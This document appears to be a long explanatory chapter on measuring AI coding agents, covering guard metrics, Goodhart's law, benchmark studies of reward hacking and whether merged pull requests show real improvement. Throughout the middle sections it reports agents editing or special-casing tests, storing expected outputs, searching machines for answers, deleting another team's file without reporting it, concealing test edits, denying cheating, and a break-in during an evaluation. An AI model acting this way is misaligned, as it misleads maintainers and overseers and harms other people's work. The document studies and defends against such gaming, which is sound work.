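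Oak also recommends stopping the loop when the score jumps unexpectedly. Iteration 30 added 0.0212 to the score, more than the whole honest phase did. This rule would have caught the tampering, but probably not the first specialised models, whose gains were about the same size as those in the honest phase.

### What one number leaves out

A program can become faster by using more memory, by handling unusual inputs wrongly or by becoming harder to read. The run-time measure registers none of these costs. Guard metrics can cover some of them. For the postage project, an acceptance rule might look like this:

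```
accept if  run time <= 0.98 * run time of the current version
      and  memory   <= 1.05 * memory of the original version
      and  all tests pass
```

The memory limit is set relative to the original version because small increases compound. If each change could use 1% more memory than the version before it, 60 accepted changes could raise memory use by 82% without breaking the rule. Guard metrics are also noisy, so they need repeated measurements as much as the main metric does.

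Bernstein reported memory as well as speed. ZJIT used an average of 101 MiB for its own work, compared with 125 MiB for the older compiler, so it didn't gain speed by using more memory. The software behind the Polaris loop originally tracked one metric, and Lütke later added support for several.

Errors on rare inputs are harder to catch because the tests may not include those inputs. In April, cpakman proposed a more cautious set of optimisations for Liquid that used the same basic technique as Lütke's, reading templates byte by byte instead of matching patterns. A review by several AI agents found three errors in cpakman's draft, involving tag names with hyphens, malformed numbers such as `1.2.3a`, and a mismatch in how the code treated the null byte, an invisible character. Hand-written scanning is prone to this kind of error, and a benchmark of normal shop templates is unlikely to reveal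 it. A maintainer can look for more by running the old and new versions on thousands of odd inputs and comparing the outputs.

For most of the optimised code, cpakman kept the old pattern matching as a fallback for inputs that the fast code can't handle. This safer version cut the benchmark time by about 12%, compared with Lütke's 53%, and added a net 147 lines.

There is no reliable guard metric for readability. A limit on added lines would catch some bloat, but dense byte-scanning code can be shorter than the clear version it replaces. Somebody has to read the change and decide whether the speed is worth the extra work for the next person who edits it. A 12% improvement may well justify 147 lines in code that runs on every page of a busy shop, but almost certainly not in the postage function, which runs once per order and takes a tiny fraction of a second.

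## Why do measures fail when agents optimise them, and how often does it happen?

Measures fail when agents optimise them because some ways of raising a number do nothing for the goal behind it, and an agent that searches hard enough will find them. Raising a success measure in such a way is called *gaming*, or reward hacking. How often agents do it depends heavily on the model, the task and the instructions. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, coding agents cheated in anywhere from under 1% to over 90% of attempts. A measure can also mislead when no agent has cheated.

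### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the warning that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. A proxy equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest score tends to select for a large error as well as high quality. Suppose an agent writes several versions of the postage function and keeps the one that an AI reviewer rates highest. If the reviewer's errors vary as much as real quality does, a version that scores 2 points above the mean can be expected to be only 1 point better than the mean. The useless changes that looked faster in noisy timings were another example of this effect. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently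 the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows the typical size of the errors can discount the score.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a proxy beyond the range in which people saw it work. For example, among functions of 10 to 200 lines, shorter ones tend to be easier to read. An agent that minimises length may produce hundreds of two-line functions, so that a developer has to open twenty of them to follow one calculation. This is hard to foresee because developers had not written code like that before.

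In the *causal* form, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Careful teams write more tests and make fewer mistakes, so projects with high coverage may well have fewer bugs. If an agent raises coverage by adding tests that check nothing, that doesn't make the team more careful. Suppressing a warning is the plainest example, because it changes only the warning count. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this form doesn't depend on noise or on a misunderstanding of how the proxy and the goal are related.

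*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. For example, a maintainer rewards an agent for passing tests, and the agent rewrites the test instead of the code. Manheim and Garrabrant compare adversarial Goodhart with a story from colonial India, where the British supposedly paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras. Gao, Schulman and Hilton didn't expect to see this form in their experiments for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) because their models weren't capable enough, but current coding agents are.

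The remedies differ too. Measuring repeatedly reduces noise, for example, but it won't reveal that an agent has edited a test.

### Effort moves to whatever is measured

An agent can harm a project just by concentrating on the work that is measured. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies the same problem in employees whose jobs have several parts. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

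Holmstrom and Milgrom's model mainly covers workers who mind how much they work in total but not how they divide that work among tasks, so a bigger reward for one task draws effort away from the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage with no reward for measured performance.

A code-improvement agent earns no wage, but its runs and the maintainers' review time are limited. If its target is the linter count, it will spend its runs on warnings and never touch a confusing tariff module that breaks no rule. The nearest equivalent of a fixed wage is to show the agent the linter's report without making the count its target. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, with strong incentives only in the first. For agents,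 this might mean one agent that clears warnings and another whose work a person judges.

A constructed example shows how much value this can cost. An agent has 100 units of effort. It spends *a* units on work that the maintainers measure and *b* units on work that they don't, and the project gains

value = √a + √b

The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort on a task adds less than the one before. The measure is √a alone.

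An agent that aims at value splits its 100 units of effort equally and produces a value of √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1. An agent that honestly maximises the measure puts all 100 into *a*, so the measure and the value are both 10.

Now suppose that the agent can also game the measure, and that each unit of gaming adds 0.1 to the measure and nothing to the value. The agent maximises

measure = √a + 0.1 × (100 − a)

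One more unit of real work adds 1/(2√a) to the measure, while one more unit of gaming adds 0.1. Real work adds more until *a* = 25, so the agent spends 25 units on it and the other 75 on gaming.

| What the agent maximises | Measured work | Unmeasured work | Gaming | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 50 | 50 | 0 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| The measure, honestly | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The measure, with gaming | 25 | 0 | 75 | 12.5 | 5 |

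The measure is highest when the value is lowest. Of the 9.1 lost in value, 4.1 is lost before the agent starts gaming the measure.

More effort doesn't raise the value. With 1,000 units, the agent still does only 25 units of real work, so the measure climbs to 102.5 and the value stays at 5. However, maintainers can make honest work the better choice without making gaming impossible. If a check halves the payoff from gaming to 0.05 per unit, the agent with 100 units does best by working honestly, and the value returns to 10. It doesn't return to 14.1, because the agent still neglects the unmeasured work.

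*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. In the example, every unit beyond the 25th is useless but does no harm. Gaming the measure would be harmful if it damaged the code, for instance by deleting features. The paper proves that harm is more likely when very large gaps between measure and goal are relatively common.

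### Tasks that no agent can pass honestly

The example assumes that an agent games its measure whenever it benefits from doing so. This is hard to test on real agents because a gamed pass can look just like an earned one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this by using tasks that cannot be passed legitimately, so any pass must be gamed.

They took existing coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. In one version, they changed a single expected value. For example, a test might require €13.40 for a parcel that should cost €12.40 according to the description. In the other version, two tests required different answers for the same input. The instructions told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had cheated.

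The experiment covered eight models from 2025: GPT-5, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, three Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. On 349 tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 76% with one altered value and 54% with contradictory tests. On 103 short programming puzzles, it cheated on only 2.9% with one altered value.

Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases or interfered with how the test compared values. In the real projects, AI monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the cheats. A monitor missed one case in which the agent had justified the wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

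### A misleading score without cheating

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied tasks that agents could pass honestly. The agents had to build 30 complete systems, from a 1,500-line program that reads a common data format to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel. They could run a visible set of tests, each of which checked one feature. Held-out tests, which the agents never saw, combined the features as real use would. The researchers then computed

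gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

One agent built a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Each kind of query worked alone, but the parts of the program couldn't pass information to each other.

The agents ran on GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. Almost all got nearly full marks on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Large gaps between the two scores were more common in large systems. The 90th-percentile gap across runs grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

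An acceptance rule can make this worse. In one run, an agent was asked to write a compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program. It wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the run, it instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a large table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search procedure chose the table because its visible score was higher.

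Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap", but the name suggests more cheating than they found. Deliberate exploits like the table were rare, and most failures resembled the database case. Some of the gap also came from the agents' lack of skill. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap for the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the compiler task grew by 25 points.

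A maintainer who relies on the visible score is misled by the same amount whether the agent couldn't connect its features or stored the answers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly argues that a measurement becomes invalid when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. The agent's intent matters more for choosing a remedy. Better tests or smaller tasks may help an agent that can't connect its features, but an agent that stores the answers will probably look for another shortcut.

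### Looking for the answer, and the newest rates

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) counted attempts to cheat instead of successes. The 20 tasks came from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed later versions of the code, which might have contained the solutions, and blocked network access, so the models had no answers to find. Eight models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Xiaomi and MiniMax each tried every task three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline.

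Nearly every model searched for the answer on some tasks. Typically, an agent first tried to solve the problem, got stuck, and then searched the project's history for a later fix. Some agents went on to search discarded data and then the rest of the machine. More models tended to search for the answer on harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 had only one flagged search, which Gui considers a normal part of that task.

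Gui gives no overall rate per run. OpenAI's models are missing because they weren't compatible with the test software. Gui believes the models learned the habit in training environments where answers had leaked, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the training.

Zhong and colleagues found the opposite in ImpossibleBench, where agents cheated more on tasks that had been easy in their original form. These results may be compatible. Honest work could never succeed in ImpossibleBench, so an agent that understood the code quickly had more time to find a way around the test.

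The most recent rates come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often each of 20 models cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

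Several of the scenarios may resemble maintenance work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan counts crossing a boundary like this as cheating, along with tampering with the scoring.

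Two models can have the same average cheating rate over 25 scenarios but cheat in very different patterns. The average is 4% for a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others, and also for a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. A maintainer can guard against the first model's cheating much more easily because it is confined to one scenario.

More capable models don't reliably cheat less. They generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench but had smaller gaps in SpecBench, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) also describes the evidence as mixed. Two of Google's models differ by more than 50 points on Gray Swan's tracker, so maintainers should check the rate for the exact model they plan to use.

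### From laboratory rates to a real project

None of these percentages is a forecast for a real project, because researchers choose tasks that tempt agents to cheat. A rough estimate for a project would be

gaming rate = (share of tasks that tempt the agent) × (rate when tempted)

If one in 50 of the postage agent's tasks involves a test that contradicts the current tariff, a model that cheats in 54% of such cases would cheat on about 1% of all its tasks. The experiments measure the rate of cheating in such cases but not how often they arise, which depends on the project.

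Some behaviour that counts as cheating in an experiment is good practice in maintenance. For example, if another project has fixed the same bug, a developer should usually look at that fix. It is still worrying if an agent searches the rest of the machine, because a maintainer's computer may hold passwords and other people's code.

Even low rates of gaming matter for code-improvement agents, for two reasons. First, the agents run often. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs would cheat about three times in a year of nightly runs, if its tasks led to cheating as often as Gray Swan's scenarios did. Second, when gamed changes pass the checks more often than honest ones, the acceptance rule raises their share among the changes it keeps. Suppose an agent games four of 100 attempted changes, and all four pass, along with a quarter of the 96 honest ones. The loop then keeps 28 changes, and one in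 seven of them is gamed, compared with one in 25 of the attempts.

### Notices, records and a way to report broken tasks

In experiments, fairly easy changes to an agent's instructions and tools have greatly reduced gaming. The table combines results from Zhong and colleagues, Ghosh's *Truthgate* (2026), and Gomez's *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026). Their tasks differ, so figures are comparable only within a row.

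| Change | Experiment | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, puzzles | Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, real projects | Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and call a person | Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Notice that an AI will review the session | Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 13% |
| Notice that the session is recorded | Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 10% |
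| Instruction not to special-case tests | Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 2% |
| Tool for reporting defects | Gomez | Eight models | 23.6% | 15.0% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | Gomez | Eight models | 23.6% | 5.3% |

Ghosh ran three Claude models on the ImpossibleBench puzzles and recorded every action in a signed log that the agent could not reach. Without any notice, Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the impossible tasks, compared with 2.8% for the larger Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for the smaller Haiku 5.5. Adding one sentence to Sonnet's instructions greatly reduced its cheating but hardly changed its success on the original, solvable tasks.

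Recording alone can't have caused this reduction, because Ghosh recorded every run, with or without a notice. The most effective sentence didn't mention observation. In another test, Ghosh falsely told the agent that one of its tools was unrecorded, and none of the remaining cheats used that tool.

The log was mainly useful as evidence. In three runs the agent changed a test, ran it and then restored the original, so the final files showed no trace of the change. Ghosh also used a scripted agent to show that an agent able to edit its log can hide actions from an automated reviewer with one rewrite. The real agent never touched an editable log in 40 runs. In the main experiment, fixed rules applied to the protected record caught 27 of the 55 cheats, while an AI judge caught all 55. Ghosh therefore recommends giving the protected record to a judge.

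Asking the agent for a final report also worked. When Ghosh did so, the agent disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats, whereas Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 when they weren't asked. But *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models tested on cybersecurity tasks wouldn't admit to cheating when asked. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran those tests with an automated monitor and treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

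Gomez gave agents a tool for reporting broken tasks, as an alternative to gaming them. Each of the nine programming problems had a faulty checker, for example one that rejected correct solutions. Agents filed 154 reports, and 153 identified the actual defect. When agents had both the tool and a written policy against gaming, six of the eight models stopped gaming entirely, and only the two Gemini models continued. The share of problems solved didn't fall.

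The baseline of 23.6% isn't typical, because Gomez included only models that had gamed at least 8% of the time in an initial test. The instructions also told agents that reporting a problem was always better than gaming the tests, so the tool may not have caused all of the first reduction, to 15.0%.

Gomez counted every edit to the test files as gaming. Of the 193 runs counted as gaming across the four main set-ups, 70 still ended in a correct solution. In a real project, correcting a faulty test and telling the maintainers may be the right thing to do.

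An agent with no safe way to abandon a task can do serious harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation that included tasks that were impossible as configured. Gomez notes that OpenAI later listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the contributing problems.

### Changing what training rewards

Model developers can also discourage gaming during training. Coding models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. If the reward depends only on passing tests, training also strengthens cheating that passes them.

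In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes an attempt to prevent this. A monitor examined each practice run for suspicious actions, such as looking up the original fix, and reduced the reward when it found one. The team regularly reviewed new runs and added any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. It then used three versions of SWE-bench to compare models trained with and without the monitor.

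| Average share of tasks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Anyone comparing only total pass rates would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, although it solved far fewer tasks without a detected shortcut.

Before adding the monitor, the Qwen Team had closed several known loopholes in the practice tasks. Agents that tampered with the tests or the scoring then passed 41% to 47% of the time, below the average of 60%, but agents that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time. As in the effort example, closing some loopholes left agents with an incentive to use the shortcuts that still worked.

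The improvement is somewhat uncertain because the same monitor was used to shape the training and to measure the result. A shortcut the monitor missed would count as an honest pass. Ghosh cites earlier research in which models trained too hard against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide their intentions and continued to cheat. The Qwen monitor examines actions, which are harder to hide than intentions, but a model could still learn shortcuts that aren't on the monitor's list.

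## Does a merged pull request show that the code improved?

A merged pull request shows that somebody with authority over the project accepted a change. It is much weaker evidence that the code improved, because that person may not have tested the change, or may be the one who set the agent to work. The usual summary is the *merge rate*:

merge rate = merged / (merged + closed without a merge)

The merge rate excludes pull requests that are still open. If the postage agent has opened 50 pull requests, and the maintainers have merged 30, closed 10 without merging and not yet decided on the other 10, its merge rate is 30 / 40 = 75%.

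### What maintainers know that tests don't

The best argument for merge rate is that people who know the project decide what to merge. A maintainer of an online shop's code may know that the shop will stop shipping to Norway next month, which makes a faster lookup of Norwegian prices pointless. No test or benchmark contains that information. According to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, the maintainers of the open-source project AutoGPT now get pull requests that work but don't fit the project's plans, and almost never get broken ones.

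*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of such knowledge. GitHub's Copilot found that the program GitButler looked up the user's name and email separately for every branch on the screen, and added a service to store them for 30 seconds. A maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because "the query system has caching built in". In the other example, Copilot cut a module's loading time from about 170 milliseconds to 13 by postponing some of the work until the program received its first INIT command. The change would have passed a benchmark of loading time, but the maintainer replied that "there is always an INIT", so every session would still do the work.

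Merge rate is also easy to calculate, because GitHub records every merge and closure. The same measure applies to pull requests that add tests, improve documentation or speed up code. An agent that can't merge its own pull requests can't raise its merge rate directly, whereas it can lower a linter's warning count by adding suppressions.

But maintainers don't always agree with each other. In METR's study, they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their own projects had already merged.

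### Running the merged changes

Qi, Li and colleagues compared merge decisions with what the changes did. They used a version of AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub, that includes 71,677 from repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), up to October 2025. They used a text filter, AI models and then their own reading to pick out 1,262 pull requests meant to make software faster or use fewer resources, opened by six agents in 582 repositories. Such changes suit the question because anyone can retest a claimed speed-up. Of the 1,105 pull requests that were no longer open, 625 (57%) had been merged.

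The researchers tested 30 of the merged fixes by building the code before and after each one and running the same operation on small, medium and large workloads, with 12 runs of each version. They counted a fix as having "delivered" if it improved performance on the large workload by at least 5% and the difference was statistically significant. If the pull request claimed a specific gain, the measurement also had to be consistent with it.

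| Result on the large workload | Merged fixes |
|---|---|
| Delivered | 18 |
| Improved, but less than claimed | 3 |
| No significant gain of 5% or more | 6 |
| Got worse | 3 |

Whether a fix made the code faster often depended on the workload. Eight of the 30 fixes were slower than the old code at one of the three sizes. A new search method in a Java library was 4.8 times faster with 600 keys but 9% slower with four, which is the number used in the pull request's own test.

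The researchers also generated tests for the changed lines and compared the outputs of the old and new versions. In 14 of the 30 fixes, they found a change in behaviour that wasn't in the description. In ten of these, the new version failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. For example, the faster Java search could miss a key if the program had added its keys in descending order. Another fix changed a permission checker so that a failed condition on one role could cancel a permission inherited from another. Both fixes were merged, so a measure based on merge rate counts them as successes.

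A reviewer would rarely have spotted a problem from the tests that came with the fixes. For 17 of the 28 fixes whose tests could run on the old code, the tests passed on the old code too, so they couldn't show that anything had improved. In a different pull request, an agent's test required a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds, but the old code already did this in 0.041 milliseconds.

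We can't take 9 in 30 as the general failure rate. The researchers chose the fixes by hand from 216 that had changed a test, and left out those that needed a network, database or user interface. This favoured small, self-contained changes, whose gains disappear most easily, so the rate may be too high. Even a random sample of 30 would leave a range of roughly 17% to 48% for the true rate. Current agents may also do better than those of 2025. But the study shows that a project can merge a performance fix that doesn't make the code faster.

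### What a rejection shows

A rejection is also hard to interpret. Qi, Li and colleagues tried to rerun 30 rejected fixes whose pull requests reported a measurement, and 23 ran. They confirmed the claims for only 6, counting a numerical claim as confirmed if the fix achieved at least half the reported gain. Another 4 fixes produced smaller gains, and 13 produced none. One database change made a query on 1,000 rows 80 times slower. In an add-on for the 3D program Blender, an agent's "before" and "after" measurements had both come from the same version of the code.

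Of the 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered what they promised, while 6 of the 23 rejected claims held. The researchers warn against concluding from this that maintainers can spot the good fixes, because the two groups were selected and tested differently. The researchers picked the rejected fixes for having a measurement, ran them only three times per version, and mostly used workloads that an AI agent had constructed. They picked the merged fixes for having a test and judged them by a stricter rule.

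Many of the rejections may not reflect a judgement of the code. Of the 480 rejections, 61% came with no stated reason, and 37% came within a day with no human comment. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3%. In 37 cases, the agent Devin closed its own pull request after about a week without activity. Each of these counts as a refusal in the merge rate, even if nobody looked at the change.

Still, merge decisions probably contain some information about readability, which is hard to measure in other ways. The researchers gave an AI judge 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository, and hid the outcomes. The judge preferred the merged fix in 33 pairs, often because it was easier to read or because the other one added unnecessary complexity. Merged fixes also tended to replace existing code more than rejected ones did. Deletions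 made up 26% of the changed lines in the typical merged fix, compared with 15% in the typical rejected one. The evidence is limited, because the judge may have seen some of these public pull requests in training, and reviewers may already have improved the merged versions.

### The same agent in different repositories

Whether a fix gets merged depends at least as much on the project that receives it as on anything the researchers measured about the fix itself. For each new agent pull request, they calculated what share of earlier agent pull requests the repository had merged before the new one arrived.

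| Earlier agent pull requests merged | Performance fixes merged |
|---|---|
| 40% or less | 33% |
| Between 40% and 91% | 57% |
| More than 91% | 84% |

The merge rate varied in a similar way with the agent's own record in the repository. It was 37% where the agent was new and 70% where the project had already merged at least 20 of its pull requests. By contrast, the merge rate was 55% for fixes that changed tests and 58% for those that didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

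An agent may have a good merge record because it has earned the maintainers' trust or because the project merges nearly everything. The study can't separate these explanations. An agent's merge rate could rise sharply if it moved to repositories that accept pull requests more readily, even if its work didn't improve.

Whether a pull request is merged can depend heavily on who submits it, so merge rate can count the same edit as both a failure and a success. This happened in crewAI, a toolkit for building AI agents. The coding agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that, by its account, put duplicate results into a language model's instructions. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved this version after seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven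 minutes later.

Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, measured how much the repository matters, using 33,596 AIDev pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. The main outcome was the time until someone merged or closed a pull request, measured on a logarithmic scale. For each group of pull requests, Russo split the variation into differences between repositories and differences within them:

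repository share = between / (between + within)

Among repositories with at least ten agent pull requests, the share was about 0.39, even after adjusting for the agent, the size of the change and known features of the repository. Russo then compared agents with people in the same 280 repositories. The variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.18). For rejections, the ratio was 2.39.

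Waiting time doesn't measure quality, and the study doesn't identify why repositories differ. The size of pull requests also varied more between repositories for agents than for people, so part of the difference may arise before review. But the result makes general rankings of agents by merge rate doubtful. Of 392 repositories in one of Russo's samples, 285 had received pull requests from only one agent, so comparing two agents largely means comparing different projects. It is much fairer to compare agents within one repository, or to compare an agent with the people who contribute there.

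### Operators who merge their own agents' work

The person who merges a change is sometimes the *operator*, the person who started the agent. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the operator's account. Among merged performance fixes, operators merged 81% of those from Codex, 95% from Cursor and 84% from Claude Code. Copilot, Devin and Jules have their own accounts, so someone else merges their pull requests.

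This arrangement inflates the merge rate because the operator can discard bad changes before they become pull requests. Suppose two agents each write ten changes to the postage project, and five of each agent's changes are good. The first agent works on its operator's computer. The operator discards the five bad changes, then opens and merges pull requests for the other five, so the merge rate is 100%. The second agent opens pull requests for all ten changes under its own account, and a maintainer merges the five good ones, so the merge rate is 50%. The agents are equally good, but the first agent's rate is higher because it leaves out the discarded changes.

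The merge also adds little new evidence when the person merging the change is the one who submitted it. Operators merged 306 of their own fixes, 209 of them within an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no written comment from a person. In one of these quick merges, the owner of the audio project wavesurfer.js merged a Codex fix four minutes after opening the pull request. The fix was meant to store sound frequencies so that zooming wouldn't recalculate them. But the new code never saved the audio it needed for comparison, so for ordinary decoded audio it still recalculated everything each time.

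Self-merging doesn't explain all the differences between agents. The merge rates of 73% for both Codex and Claude Code, 50% for Copilot and 30% for Devin are consistent with it. But Cursor's rate was only 42% despite its operators' control, and Jules, which has its own account, reached 73%, though on only 15 fixes.

Russo found that, for agents in general, 9.6% of resolved pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's. Some operators had probably read the code before opening the pull request, but there is no record that a second person checked it.

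People also merge their own work, which can raise the human merge rate that agents are compared against. Qi, Li and colleagues compared 1,059 agent pull requests, almost all by Devin, with 953 human ones in five repositories. The merge rate was 41% for the agents and 80% for the people. When they counted only merges by someone other than the pull request's author, the rate was 39% for the agents and 35% for the people. Most of the apparent human advantage came from developers who merged their own changes without anyone's recorded approval.

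Maintainers should record who merged each pull request and report self-merges separately. For instance, Holloran, who designed the agents, merged 33 of 36 pull requests. Those merges show that Holloran was satisfied with the changes, but not that an independent reviewer would have been.

### The rates GitHub's teams report

GitHub's own teams report fairly high merge rates for standing tasks. They usually divide the number of merged pull requests by the number proposed, so pull requests that are still open lower the rate. The first six rows below come from GitHub's agent factory.

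| Workflow | Purpose | Merged / proposed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Function Refactor | Find functions in the wrong file | 112 / 142 | 79% |
| Large File Simplifier | Split up very long files | 26 / 33 | 79% |
| Duplicate Code Detector | Find repeated logic | 76 / 96 | 79% |
| Daily Documentation Updater | Keep documentation current | 57 / 59 | 97% |
| Documentation Unbloat | Shorten documentation | 88 / 103 | 85% |
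| Documentation Noob Tester | Find steps that confuse new users | 9 / 21 | 43% |
| Repo Assist | Help maintainers with old projects | Not given | About 80% |
| Aspire documentation agent | Document new features | 82 / 82 | 100% |

GitHub doesn't say who merged the factory's pull requests. The work was mostly in the team's own repository, so the reviewers were probably the people who built the agents or their colleagues. They know the code well, but they may be unusually patient with the agents.

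The three refactoring workflows also didn't write most of the code that their merge rates describe. They opened issues, and other agents turned those issues into pull requests. The merge rates therefore leave out many suggestions that never reached a pull request. The factory's Typist, which looks for loosely typed code, wrote 57 reports that led to 22 issues, 25 pull requests and 19 merges. Its merge rate is 76%, but most of its reports never became an issue.

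*Repo Assist* (Syme, 2026) describes an agent that labels issues, answers questions and proposes fixes, while the maintainer keeps control by reviewing its pull requests. The figure of about 80% comes from a discussion among the maintainers of fsprojects, a community collection of projects in the programming language F#, and refers to projects where Syme used the agent to clear old issues and prepare releases. Syme also helped to create GitHub's agentic workflows, so this isn't an independent assessment.

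The same discussion describes a failure in which Syme added Repo Assist to a neglected database project, but another contributor turned out to have a better plan for overhauling it. The project removed the agent and closed all its pull requests. The merge rate there was evidently zero because the project didn't need the agent's work, and the individual changes may still have been good.

The Aspire team at Microsoft has a more convincing arrangement. Whenever someone merges a change to its product, an agent decides whether users need new documentation and, if so, drafts it. The agent can't merge anything. The engineer who shipped the feature reviews the draft, and this is more convincing because that engineer knows the subject and didn't write the instructions for the draft. GitHub reports that 396 product changes between early May and early June 2026 led to 82 drafts, all of which the team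 merged.

According to the account, the 100% merge rate is a sign that the agent picks the right changes to document. The rate suggests that few of the drafts were unnecessary, but it can't show whether the agent missed changes that needed documentation. If 20 of the other 314 product changes had also needed it, the merge rate would still be 100%. The team had earlier made the agent more selective, after closing 9 of 69 drafts from a version that documented purely internal changes. A stricter agent produces fewer unwanted drafts but may also miss more necessary ones, and merge rate reflects only the first effect. To measure the second, someone would have to read a sample of the changes that the agent skipped.

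### Review time as a cost

Merge rate gives a corrected comma the same weight as a repaired security hole, and it leaves out the time that people spend reviewing. A better measure would subtract that time from the value of the merged changes:

net gain = value of merged changes − review time for all proposals

Both terms are in hours. The value of a change is the maintainers' time it saves, and the review time includes time spent on proposals they reject. Suppose the postage project tries two agents.

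| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 100 | 20 |
| Merged | 90 | 10 |
| Merge rate | 90% | 50% |
| Value of each merged change | 0.1 hours | 4 hours |
| Total value | 9 hours | 40 hours |
| Review time per proposal | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total review time | 8.3 hours | 10 hours |
| Net gain | 0.7 hours | 30 hours |

Agent A has a much higher merge rate than Agent B, but it saves the maintainers about 40 minutes in total. Agent B saves them nearly four working days, even though they reject half of its proposals.

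The merge rate an agent needs to break even depends on its proposals:

break-even merge rate = review time per proposal / value per merged change

Agent A needs a merge rate of 5 / 6, or 83%, to break even, because each merged change is worth only six minutes. Agent B needs 30 / 240, or 12.5%. If A's merge rate fell to 79%, the figure for GitHub's refactoring workflows, it would take more of the maintainers' time than it saved. Changes from those workflows may well be worth far more than Agent A's, but we can't tell that from the merge rate alone.

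An agent that tries to maximise its merge rate therefore has a reason to become more like Agent A. The performance fixes suggest that choosing safer changes would raise the rate. The merge rate was 62% for fixes that touched at most one file of production code (the code that users run), 57% for two files and 51% for three or more. Merged fixes were also smaller, with a median of 90 changed lines compared with 159 for rejected ones. Small changes are often good because they are easier to review and undo, but the agent may avoid valuable, difficult tasks that might lower its merge rate. GitHub attributes the 43% merge rate of its Documentation Noob Tester to exploratory suggestions, some of which were too ambitious to carry out immediately. Dropping the ambitious ones would probably raise the rate but could make the agent less useful.

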